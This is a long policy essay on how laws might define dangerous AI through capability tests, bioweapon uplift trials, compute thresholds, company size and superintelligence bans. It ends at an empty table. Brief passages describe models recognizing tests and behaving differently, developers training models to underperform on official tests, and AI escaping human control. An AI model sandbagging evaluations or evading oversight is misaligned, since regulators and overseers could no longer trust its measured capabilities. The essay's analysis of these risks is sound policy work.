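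The writer TsviBT asked whether fuzzy definitions of AGI are a problem, given that "the legal system uses fuzzy definitions all the time". Courts do apply open standards, such as recklessness. Hernandez replies that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but might not survive a mistake about AGI. She also expects an AGI ban to resemble the EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices, such as social scoring. The Act bans selling or using such systems but not building them, and it punishes violations mainly with fines. Companies could treat the fines as a business cost and work right up to the edge of the definition, as multinationals do with tax. By her rough estimate, they escape 80 percent of what the law was meant to stop.

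The tax example partly supports TsviBT. Tax codes are among the most precise laws, and companies avoid tax by arranging their affairs around the exact wording. Many countries have responded with general anti-avoidance rules, which are deliberately broad. An AI law could similarly define a dangerous capability precisely and add a broader clause against designing a model to fall just short of that definition.

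### Weighing plutonium and testing a model

Hernandez uses nuclear arms control as her model. Its rules refer to measurable things, such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, a missile that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, and a test explosion with any nuclear yield. For AI, she suggests the ability to replicate without human help, to acquire resources on a large scale, or to deceive systematically, though she offers these only as illustrations. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also lists precursors.

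Most of the nuclear figures that Hernandez describes as bans serve other purposes. The two weights are the International Atomic Energy Agency's "significant quantities", the approximate amounts from which someone might be able to make a bomb. A country may lawfully own far more, and Japan has tonnes of plutonium from its power reactors. Inspectors use the figures to decide how much missing material they must be able to detect. The missile figures come from a voluntary arrangement among exporting countries. The nuclear precedent therefore supports thresholds for inspection and licensing at least as well as it supports thresholds for bans.

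Fissile material is also much easier to measure than an AI model's ability. Eight kilograms of plutonium weighs the same on any accurate scale. Testers have to elicit a model's ability, which means finding the instructions, software tools and working conditions that bring out its best performance. Two competent teams can get different scores from the same model. If the score is low, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out.

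Capability tests also track danger less closely than measurements of plutonium do. Physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody knows which score on a virology exam corresponds to a usable weapon. The amount of plutonium in a stockpile also stays the same from year to year, while a model that fails a test may pass it three months later because somebody has trained it further or connected it to better tools.

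### From an ability to a legal test

A legal test is still possible, but drafters have to specify much more than a weight. Suppose legislators want to identify models that help people make biological weapons.

Testing for a dangerous capability starts with naming it. Frazier proposes supervised access to biological design capabilities, with security protocols and monitoring for systems that can predict how proteins fold or optimize genetic sequences. Drug researchers routinely use such systems, so this wording covers much ordinary medical research. A definition such as "helping someone produce and release a pathogen capable of mass casualties" is narrower and closer to the danger.

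Legislators then have to specify whom the model helps. A novice might learn a lot from a model even if a virologist would learn nothing from it. A virologist might also benefit from a page of mostly bad ideas by recognizing the one good one. They might choose people with an undergraduate science degree and almost no laboratory experience.

The baseline is what those people could do without the model. If regulators compare each model only with the one before it, the danger can grow without any model crossing the threshold. If ten releases in a row each raise the chance of success by 20 percent, the chance ends up more than six times as high. A fixed baseline, such as the internet without any AI models, prevents this.

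Testers can't ask volunteers to make a real pathogen, so they have to use a substitute task. Written questions are cheap and quick but leave out the manual work. Laboratory work with a harmless virus is more realistic but takes months and costs far more, so a law might use training compute as a first filter for which models need laboratory testing.

The test also needs a passing score. A ratio alone can mislead. Raising the chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000 quadruples it but adds only 3 successes for every 100,000 people who try, while raising it from 20 to 40 percent adds 20,000 successes, even though the chance only doubles. A sensible law would probably set a minimum for both the ratio and the number of added successes.

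The remaining part is the margin for error. Suppose the law covers a model if novices who use it complete the task at least twice as often as novices without it. A trial finds that they complete it 1.4 times as often, but because the trial is small, the true ratio could plausibly be between 0.7 and 2.6. This result can't prove either that the ratio is at least 2 or that it is below 2, so the law applies if the developer bears the burden of proof but not if the government does. Legislators could overlook this choice while debating whether the threshold should be 2 or 3, even though it decides the result in this case.

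### A trial with 153 novices

Those numbers are close to real ones. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work that could also help someone make a weapon. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with almost no hands-on laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

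Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was completion of the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that gene therapists use. The researchers set the goals but gave no protocols, so participants had to work out the methods and choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

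Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three central tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from the models cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

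Other measures provide weak evidence of a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Using a statistical model of the data from all the tasks, the researchers later estimated that AI makes success at a typical similar task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated about an 85 percent probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the preregistered result.

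The trial had little chance of finding a significant difference, though newspapers and lobbyists could still summarize its results as "no significant difference". The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the central tasks. The actual completion rates were lower, and at those rates a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

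The result is even weaker evidence about later models. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended. Those models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which held participants back in the assembly task. Developers can fix these weaknesses. People also get better at using AI. In the trial, 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. But the trial was also easier than a real attack would be, because it supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants do each step separately.

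The choice of task can change the finding. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems that they could solve at a computer. Access to AI models raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Regulators who tested written work would conclude that models help novices a great deal, but those who tested laboratory work would have no clear result. A law would also need to specify how to calculate the improvement. The study reports a 4.16-fold increase in the odds of a correct answer, but accuracy rose only about 3.4 times. A statutory threshold of "four times" would therefore cover these models only if it were measured in odds.

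Speed is also a problem. Laboratory work for the trial ended in August 2025, and the results came out the following February. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and announced the next version in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). An eight-week trial of Mythos 5.1 would barely have finished before its successor arrived. A law that required such a trial for every release would in effect limit the speed of AI development. Some people would welcome that, but legislators should choose it openly rather than bring it in as a testing rule.

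### Known weapons and new ones

A test with novices also leaves out capable attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, therefore sets two thresholds, one for existing weapons and one for weapons that someone would have to invent.

| Part of the test | Non-novel weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Significantly helps people make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it | Can replace the scarce expertise needed to design a new one and use it |
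| People helped | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| Baseline | Not specified | The team would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, with AI no better than in 2023 |
| Harm | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
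| Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 | Treated as crossed, as a precaution | Not crossed |

Distinguishing known weapons from new ones is useful for a law because they call for different safeguards. Known weapons become more dangerous when thousands of people can make them, so blocking most requests from the public removes much of the risk. One competent team might be enough to develop a new weapon, and it would have the money and patience to get around ordinary safeguards or steal the model. California's phrase "expert-level assistance" does not distinguish between these cases.

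The novel-weapons line is also better drafted. It specifies who gets the help and how bad the weapon would be, and its 2023 baseline stays fixed as models improve. The other line depends on the word "significantly" and has no baseline. Anthropic concedes in its system card for Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's abilities and tests, that it is hard to be sure whether a model crosses that line. The company applies the safeguards anyway. A regulator could also act despite this doubt if the consequence were a filter on some answers, but could hardly do so if it were a prison sentence.

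Because the policy is voluntary, Anthropic can also change its thresholds. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the novel-weapons threshold used to refer to helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", but since May 2026 a model meets it only if it can substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification that better matches the danger it has in mind, and that may be right. But a model that greatly speeds up an expert team without replacing the best specialist would seem to meet the old threshold and not the new one. If the threshold were in a statute, a company could not change it alone, though the legislature might take years to correct a bad one.

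### When models pass the tests

The tests behind these thresholds are becoming less useful. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 lists a mark for each automated test, and the company considers scores above it notable. On two long virology tasks, the mark was 0.80, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a test of practical virology questions, the mark was the average score of human experts, 0.221, and the model scored 0.58. A test is saturated when most new models exceed the mark, and it then no longer helps distinguish a somewhat dangerous model from a very dangerous one.

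Mythos 5.1 also exceeded the marks set for both automated tests for novel weapons. In one, which involved designing RNA sequences, it matched the best of 57 skilled people the testers had measured on the same task. Anthropic still decided that the model had not crossed the line, because it regards exceeding these marks as necessary but not sufficient for crossing it. It relied largely on experts who had tried to plan attacks with the model's help. They found that the model rarely offered new ideas, reassured users when it should have warned them of obstacles, and made errors that only a specialist would catch.

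These reasons are sensible but hard to put into a statute. The experts rated the model's help from 0, no better than a textbook, to 4, comparable to a world-leading expert. The median among the biologists was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0, so a panel of three could reach a different result if one member were replaced. In another exercise, by contrast, five teams used the model to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease, and the graders could not reliably tell the plans of general biologists from those of plant-disease specialists. In that setting the model did replace a good deal of specialist knowledge, though there were only five teams and the specialists were not necessarily among the best in the world.

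An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, also finds that most of Anthropic's decision depends on this kind of human testing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the next version, Mythos 5.2, did not cross the novel-weapons line either, but asks what result would have crossed it. In one exercise, graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the results without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Nobody had said in advance whether 15 days, or even 30, would be too many. Mowshowitz doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Without a stated number or procedure, a court also could not tell whether a developer had applied the threshold honestly.

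Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was more definite. It specified tests in advance and called for a sixfold safety buffer, so that a model would set off a warning well before further scaling made it dangerous. The company dropped both in 2024, explaining that fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the science was not good enough to say how large the buffer should be. This is strong evidence against writing particular tests into a statute, but weaker evidence against having a regulator choose them and replace them every few months.

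Tests can also underestimate a model's capabilities. Anthropic (2026) admitted in its log of policy changes that some of its early evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A safety-trained model may refuse to answer, so testers use a version without that training. The company suspects that this version has somewhat worse judgment than the finished product. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its assessment of whether models might act against their developers, since models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

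Those errors were unintentional, but a law with penalties would give developers a reason to make more of them. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software that detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. An AI developer could train a model to do badly on the exact subjects of an official test. It could also get a low score just by putting little effort into eliciting the model's best work, and a prosecutor would struggle to distinguish that from ordinary haste. Hernandez predicts that companies will find ways around limits on computing power, and they could do the same with capability tests.

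Independent testers and secret questions would help. The RNA task, for example, used unpublished data, so no model could have learned the answers during training. Secrecy partly conflicts with the principle that developers should be able to tell whether a duty applies to them. To limit that conflict, a regulator could publish the ability being tested, the people helped, the baseline and the score that triggers the duty, and keep only the tasks confidential.

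### The same ability in defense and attack

Even a perfect test of a model's capabilities would not show how people will use them. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs roughly 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, either of which an attacker could have used to run programs on other people's servers without a password. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the security firm Calif had found the first flaw in August with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. A team at Google's security company Wiz found the flaws independently some weeks later, also with AI models.

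*PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* (Tredger, 2026) quotes the BBC's Joe Tidy as saying that researchers had suspected a weakness in 2024 but could not work out how anyone would exploit it until AI produced a method. The defenders needed a working attack to show that the danger was real, so they used the same ability that a criminal would want. Details reportedly leaked before the fixes were ready, and *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) describes attempts to use the flaws before PHP had released the fixes.

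If a law had banned any model that can find and exploit a critical flaw in widely used software, the audits could not have used one, and the flaws might have stayed in PHP until someone with worse intentions found them. OpenAI regards the case as proof that AI can help defenders find such flaws before criminals do. But Calif used only generally available models, which criminals could also have used, so this one success does not show that defenders will usually find the flaws first.

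Calif also considers its knowledge of PHP's history more important than the model. If that is right, a test with novices might have found little danger in the same model that helped professionals break into most of the web. For cyberattacks, a legal test should probably measure how much the model helps a skilled person, whereas tests for known biological weapons usually measure how much it helps a novice.

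Defenders and attackers need the same ability, so a law can separate them only by controlling who gets access and on what terms. Anthropic does this by offering one model in two versions. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organizations have to apply for access and show that their work is beneficial. Under a similar law, a model that tested positive for a dangerous ability would remain legal, but its developer would have to control access to that ability. This works only as long as the developer keeps the model's weights private.

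Controlled access can also restrict too much. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut by about 85 percent the number of biology requests that an earlier Fable model blocked, because the safeguards had been stopping too much harmless work. It kept the blocks on dual-use subjects such as virology and toxicology, where a vaccine researcher and a weapons maker may ask the same question. A company can correct such an error quickly, but if a statute listed the forbidden subjects, researchers would have to wait for an amendment. Slow vetting can also hurt defenders. The two teams that found the PHP flaws did so only weeks apart, so a defender who waits two months for approval may be too late.

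## Using computing power and company size as stand-ins for danger

Nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists, and good tests can take months. Laws on frontier AI therefore start from a proxy threshold, a measurable stand-in for danger. Most use training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, used to train a model. Some also set a threshold for the developer's size.

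Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons why compute suits regulators. Large training runs need so much hardware and electricity that they are hard to hide. Governments can control who buys the chips. Compute can also be expressed as a number, unlike a model's abilities. Bommasani and colleagues add that developers can estimate compute before training, as they would for their own budgets, which gives them time to prepare for any duties.

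A compute threshold also exempts most researchers. Suppose the graduate student described earlier has eight modern AI chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second. In a month they would perform about 8 × 10^21 operations. At that rate the student would need 100 years to reach 10^25, the threshold in the EU AI Act, and 1,000 years to reach 10^26, the threshold in California's SB 53. A company that rented such chips at $2 an hour each would pay about $140 million for 10^26 operations.

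### Two models on either side of the line

The formula C = 6ND closely approximates the compute needed to train the kind of model behind today's chatbots. C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. To predict each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six.

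A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is just under the EU's line. With 120 billion parameters and the same text, the figure is 1.08 × 10^25, just over it. The Act presumes that the larger model poses a systemic risk, so its developer has to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The developer of the smaller model does not.

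The larger model took 20 percent more compute but is hardly more dangerous. According to Ansari, the compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months, which means it grows by 20 percent in about seven weeks. The larger model would probably be slightly better at most things, but nobody has found a dangerous ability that appears at 111 billion parameters, where the line falls in this example. The formula also doesn't account for the text's subject, so a trillion tokens of recipes count as much as a trillion tokens of virology. And the larger model's developer could get back under the line by training on 13.8 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, probably with little effect on the model.

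Every numerical rule, including the minimum driving age, produces pairs like this, so one pair is a weak objection. A fairer test of a compute threshold is whether models far above it are generally more dangerous than models far below it. They probably are when the models are general-purpose, of the same generation, and built by similar methods. The threshold works much less well when methods differ.

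Even counting training operations can be difficult. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for any one token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). The number of operations depends on the parameters in use, so K3 would pass 10^25 operations after training on about 16 trillion tokens and 10^26 after about 160 trillion. An official who put all 2.8 trillion parameters into the formula would think it passed 10^26 at 6 trillion tokens.

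### The thresholds in law

| Law or bill | Training compute | Size of developer | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10^25 FLOP | No test | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to assess and reduce it |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked January 2025) | More than 10^26 | No test | Reports to the federal government |
| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26, including later modifications | "Large" if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | All frontier developers publish transparency reports and report incidents; large ones also publish a risk plan |
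| FRONTIER Act (pending) | More than 10^26, including later modifications | "Large" and "very large", by revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Adds yearly audits for large developers and a licensed outside assessor for very large ones |

SB 53 uses the compute threshold to define frontier developers and the revenue test to determine which of them have heavier duties. New York uses the same two figures. According to Gluck's summary of California's enforcement clause, the attorney general can seek civil penalties only from large developers, so a smaller frontier developer could apparently skip its transparency report without being fined.

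Revenue is easy to check because accountants already calculate it, but it has little to do with danger. A company that sells nothing while it spends billions on one powerful model is a small developer under SB 53, unless it belongs to a group whose combined revenue exceeds $500 million. A retailer with $5 billion in revenue would count as large if it trained a single frontier model. Bommasani and colleagues advise against ordinary measures of company size for this reason. The Chinese company DeepSeek built very influential models while it was small, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may also look small by measures such as the number of employees.

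Federal legislators have moved partway toward this advice. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft Great American AI Act used California's $500 million revenue test. The later FRONTIER Act is based mainly on a company's AI spending. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte that tying coverage to research spending keeps start-ups outside the bill's scope.

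A developer must meet both figures to count as large, so the bill keeps some of the weakness of a revenue test. A laboratory that spent $20 billion over three years and earned $40 million would not qualify. It would have to publish a transparency report when it released a new model, but would not need a risk plan or an audit. If it kept its best model for its own use, very little of the bill would apply to it.

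The bill also lets an official at the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. The official must take account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the compute threshold, because more companies will exceed it, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they produce the same abilities with less compute. In a copy of the bill from the US House of Representatives, the compute threshold appears as "10✖26", or 260 operations if read literally, which would cover every general-purpose model ever trained. The sponsors' summary has 10^26, and a court would surely treat the other figure as a misprint.

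### How a dangerous model can stay below the line

The most general problem is that better algorithms have greatly reduced the compute needed for a given level of ability. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements in training methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute researchers needed to develop each one. It concludes that caps on compute alone would be unlikely to slow such improvements dramatically. A shortage of chips may even encourage them. According to Fortune (2026), Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to concentrate on efficiency. Moonshot says its new methods made K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. With a gain of that size, a developer could use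 4 × 10^25 operations to train a model that used to require 10^26, and SB 53 would not cover it.

Frontier developers keep using more compute. If the amount doubles every six months, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold that once covered only a few leading models soon covers many ordinary ones. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 for this reason. Raising it would relieve developers of ordinary models but also exempt more of the efficient ones, so no single threshold can correct both errors.

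Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, lets a developer benefit from compute that somebody else paid for. Suppose a company trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens written by a stronger model. By the formula, this takes 3.6 × 10^23 operations, about 3.6% of the EU's threshold. If the stronger model has 300 billion parameters, writing the text takes about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, more than three times as many as training on it. A law has to specify whether the operations used to write the text count, and whether any of those used to train the stronger model do. Legal duties now depend on these choices, so *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes standard ways to make them.

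Users can also get more out of a finished model by using more compute to run it. If a model finds a working attack on a piece of software in 2 percent of attempts, 100 independent attempts give an 87 percent chance that at least one succeeds, and the user can easily tell which one worked. Developers can also let a model reason for longer or connect it to software tools. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that would otherwise need 10^26 operations in training might need only 10^24 if extra compute at the time of use makes up the difference. None of the EU, US and British compute thresholds that Ansari reviews count compute at the time of use. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues more broadly that nearly every major AI regulation is based on the assumption that progress comes mainly from ever larger initial training runs.

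Legislators have dealt better with fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act add the compute for later modifications to the original total, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by stopping just short of 10^26 operations and calling the rest of the training fine-tuning. But this rule may cover too much. Suppose a university laboratory downloads a model that took 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with another 10^20, about a millionth as many. On one reading of SB 53, the laboratory has trained a frontier model. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute. That would exempt the laboratory, but also anyone who used equally little compute to remove the model's safeguards.

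Specialized models can be dangerous with far less compute than general ones. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens of genetic sequence would take 1.2 × 10^23 operations, less than 1/800 of California's threshold. The model might be very good at redesigning a virus even if it were useless at conversation. SB 53 would not cover it at any size, because the law defines frontier models as a type of foundation model, which must have broad training data and general abilities. Executive Order 14110 had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That would have covered this model and many others built to design medicines, though the order required only reporting.

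These gaps remain even if developers count honestly, and regulators mostly have to rely on the developers' own figures. None of the governments Ansari studied had an independent way to verify reported compute. Cloud companies' billing records would help. Software can also recognize AI training with about 95 percent accuracy when the customer cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against a customer trying to disguise the work. Bommasani and colleagues note that an earlier New York AI law let companies decide whether it applied to them, and few complied.

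### Three months behind

A compute threshold may gain little time, because open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the leading closed models by only months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched the score of each leading open-weight model. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 on the day Moonshot released the weights. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, which uses a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

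Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so Moonshot reached this level without a new base model. The model may be below California's threshold unless Moonshot used about ten times as much text as in the 15-trillion-token example, or a great deal of compute in later training. A law could then impose duties on the first company to reach a dangerous ability but not on the company that gave everyone the same ability three months later.

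However, general scores aren't enough to determine how dangerous a model is. The British and American governments' testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI (2026), found in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* that K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models on tests of hacking ability. The gap in general ability may therefore understate the gap in a particular danger, though the latter can close quickly. Three months after K3's release, according to Franzen, K3.1 Pro excelled at software-security work.

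### Comparing each model with the best

A law could cover any model close to the best of its time, instead of counting operations. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if its scores on a wide range of tests are at most a year behind the best. They offer the definition for research and policy discussion and accept that regulators may prefer something easier to administer.

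This definition is based on results, so a developer cannot avoid it by using better algorithms or distillation. By Raschka's figures, it covers both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo, however much compute they took. It also keeps up with the technology without an amendment every two years. It exempts students with small experimental models and anyone who works with models more than a year behind. But unless the law also required a minimum amount of new training, it would cover a university laboratory that fine-tunes Kimi K3.1 Pro, because the result is still nearly as good as the best models.

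A relative definition misses specialized models, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. It also stops covering models that are still dangerous once they fall far enough behind the frontier, which happens sooner when the best models improve quickly. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen in 2026 can still do so in 2028, when it may be too far behind to be covered.

Developers would also find it hard to plan, because whether a new model falls within a year of the best depends on what competitors release in the meantime. A company might learn only after training that the law applied to it. The law would have to name the tests and say whether unreleased models count toward the state of the art. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Outsiders could not work out the threshold if those models counted, but excluding them would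 make the threshold public at the risk of leaving it months behind what companies can do.

The pace of progress also affects how many systems the law covers. Brundage and colleagues warn that a slowdown could leave very few systems covered, because last year's best score would be close to this year's. A slowdown would not make the uncovered models harmless. If competitors caught up during the slowdown, the number covered would rise again, even though no model had become more dangerous.

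### Regulating the company

Another approach is to give the company duties that cover everything it does with AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend this for audits. They argue that risk comes from the combination of a company's software, computing hardware and decision-making, and that a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. An inspector who looks only at one finished model may learn nothing about how easily an employee could steal it.

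The way companies spend their compute supports this approach. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that developers spend most of their R&D compute budget on work other than the final runs that produce their released models. A rule that counts only one model's training therefore leaves out most of a company's R&D compute. A company could spend more than $1.2 billion, at the rental price above, training ten models with 9 × 10^25 operations each and never produce a "frontier model" under SB 53. The FRONTIER Act's spending tiers would not solve this, because they apply only once a company passes 10^26 operations with a single model.

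A test based only on company size might cover any group that spends more than $1 billion on AI development in three years. Universities and most start-ups would be exempt, whatever they built. The student could fine-tune a powerful open model without checking how much compute went into it. Researchers inside a covered company would lose that freedom, though the company could write one set of safety procedures for all its experiments instead of classifying each model.

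A spending test misses small organizations with powerful models. Distillation and downloadable weights make such models easier to get every year, and a group that wants to build a biological weapon will not have a billion-dollar research budget. The test can also cover a bank or car manufacturer that spends heavily on AI for fraud detection or driver assistance, so it would need to count only spending on general-purpose models. Companies would then dispute which salaries and chips belonged in that category. The FRONTIER Act at least counts a company together with its affiliates, so a company cannot get below the threshold just by dividing its research among subsidiaries.

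### Using compute only to decide whom to examine

Many defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms but argue that regulators should use compute only to choose which developers to examine, and then base each developer's obligations on the findings. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that if legislators use compute at all, it may work best as an easy first filter. Ansari calls thresholds useful for screening but insufficient on their own.

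Using the threshold to trigger a test is a good answer to the complaint about the 120-billion-parameter model. If the model turns out to be harmless, the developer has lost only the time and money spent on testing. For a company that has paid $140 million for a training run, a $1 million evaluation adds less than 1 percent to the cost. As in the earlier example of 1,000 projects, a law can be broad if it places little burden on harmless projects, so legislators could set a fairly low threshold.

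Treating the compute threshold as a first filter is a weaker answer to the complaint about the virus-design model, because nobody examines models below the threshold. A law needs another way to reach them. Under the EU AI Act, officials can designate general-purpose models trained with less than 10^25 operations, based on factors such as test results, the size of the training data and the number of business users. A scientific panel can also alert officials to models that the threshold missed. A highly specialized biology model might still fall outside the Act's definition of general-purpose AI. SB 53 has no comparable procedure and only encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller foundation models.

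A compute filter also needs to be followed by an examination of the models it selects. The FRONTIER Act requires very large developers to hire licensed assessors, but SB 53 mostly leaves developers to assess themselves. And the argument that compute is only a filter does not support proposals that use it to decide what is forbidden, such as a proposed treaty on superintelligence with much lower limits than any of these laws. Under a ban, a developer over the limit cannot get permission by showing that its model is harmless.

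## Bans on superintelligence and the problem of saying what it is

Since 2025, campaigners and legislators have proposed bans on artificial superintelligence, AI that exceeds humans at most or all cognitive tasks. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build such AI safely, and strong public support for building it.

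A criminal law has to settle borderline cases that a public statement can leave open. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23 (S. 5493 in the Senate). The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and any system with certain warning signs, pause other advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

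### From matching humans to exceeding them

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence in the three weeks between announcing their proposed ban and introducing the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their September 3 summary, defined superintelligence as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The bill covers a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

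Both changes narrow the ban. A system that only matches people would usually count as AGI, a lower level than superintelligence. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and Axios reports that its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Brockman was right, the announced definition would have covered a product that was already on sale. Under the later wording, OpenAI could argue that Astra equals people but does not beat them. "Most" is also stricter than "a broad range", which might describe 30 occupations out of 100.

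The September 3 summary also covered any system that "can easily be modified" to reach the human level. This wording stops a developer from leaving out the last step of training and calling the result legal. But a prosecutor would have to prove what a modified system could do even though nobody had built it. The word "easily" is also a problem, because a change that is easy for OpenAI may be impossible for a graduate student.

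An earlier Senate bill used similar elements for a much milder purpose. S. 2938, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would set up a federal program to evaluate advanced AI. According to Congress.wiki, the program would, among other tasks, help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach superintelligence. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes the systems of interest as ones that can work alone for long stretches, equal or outperform people in most cognitive domains, *and* perhaps rewrite themselves to escape human control.

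| Text | Compared with people | Range of tasks | Other conditions | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
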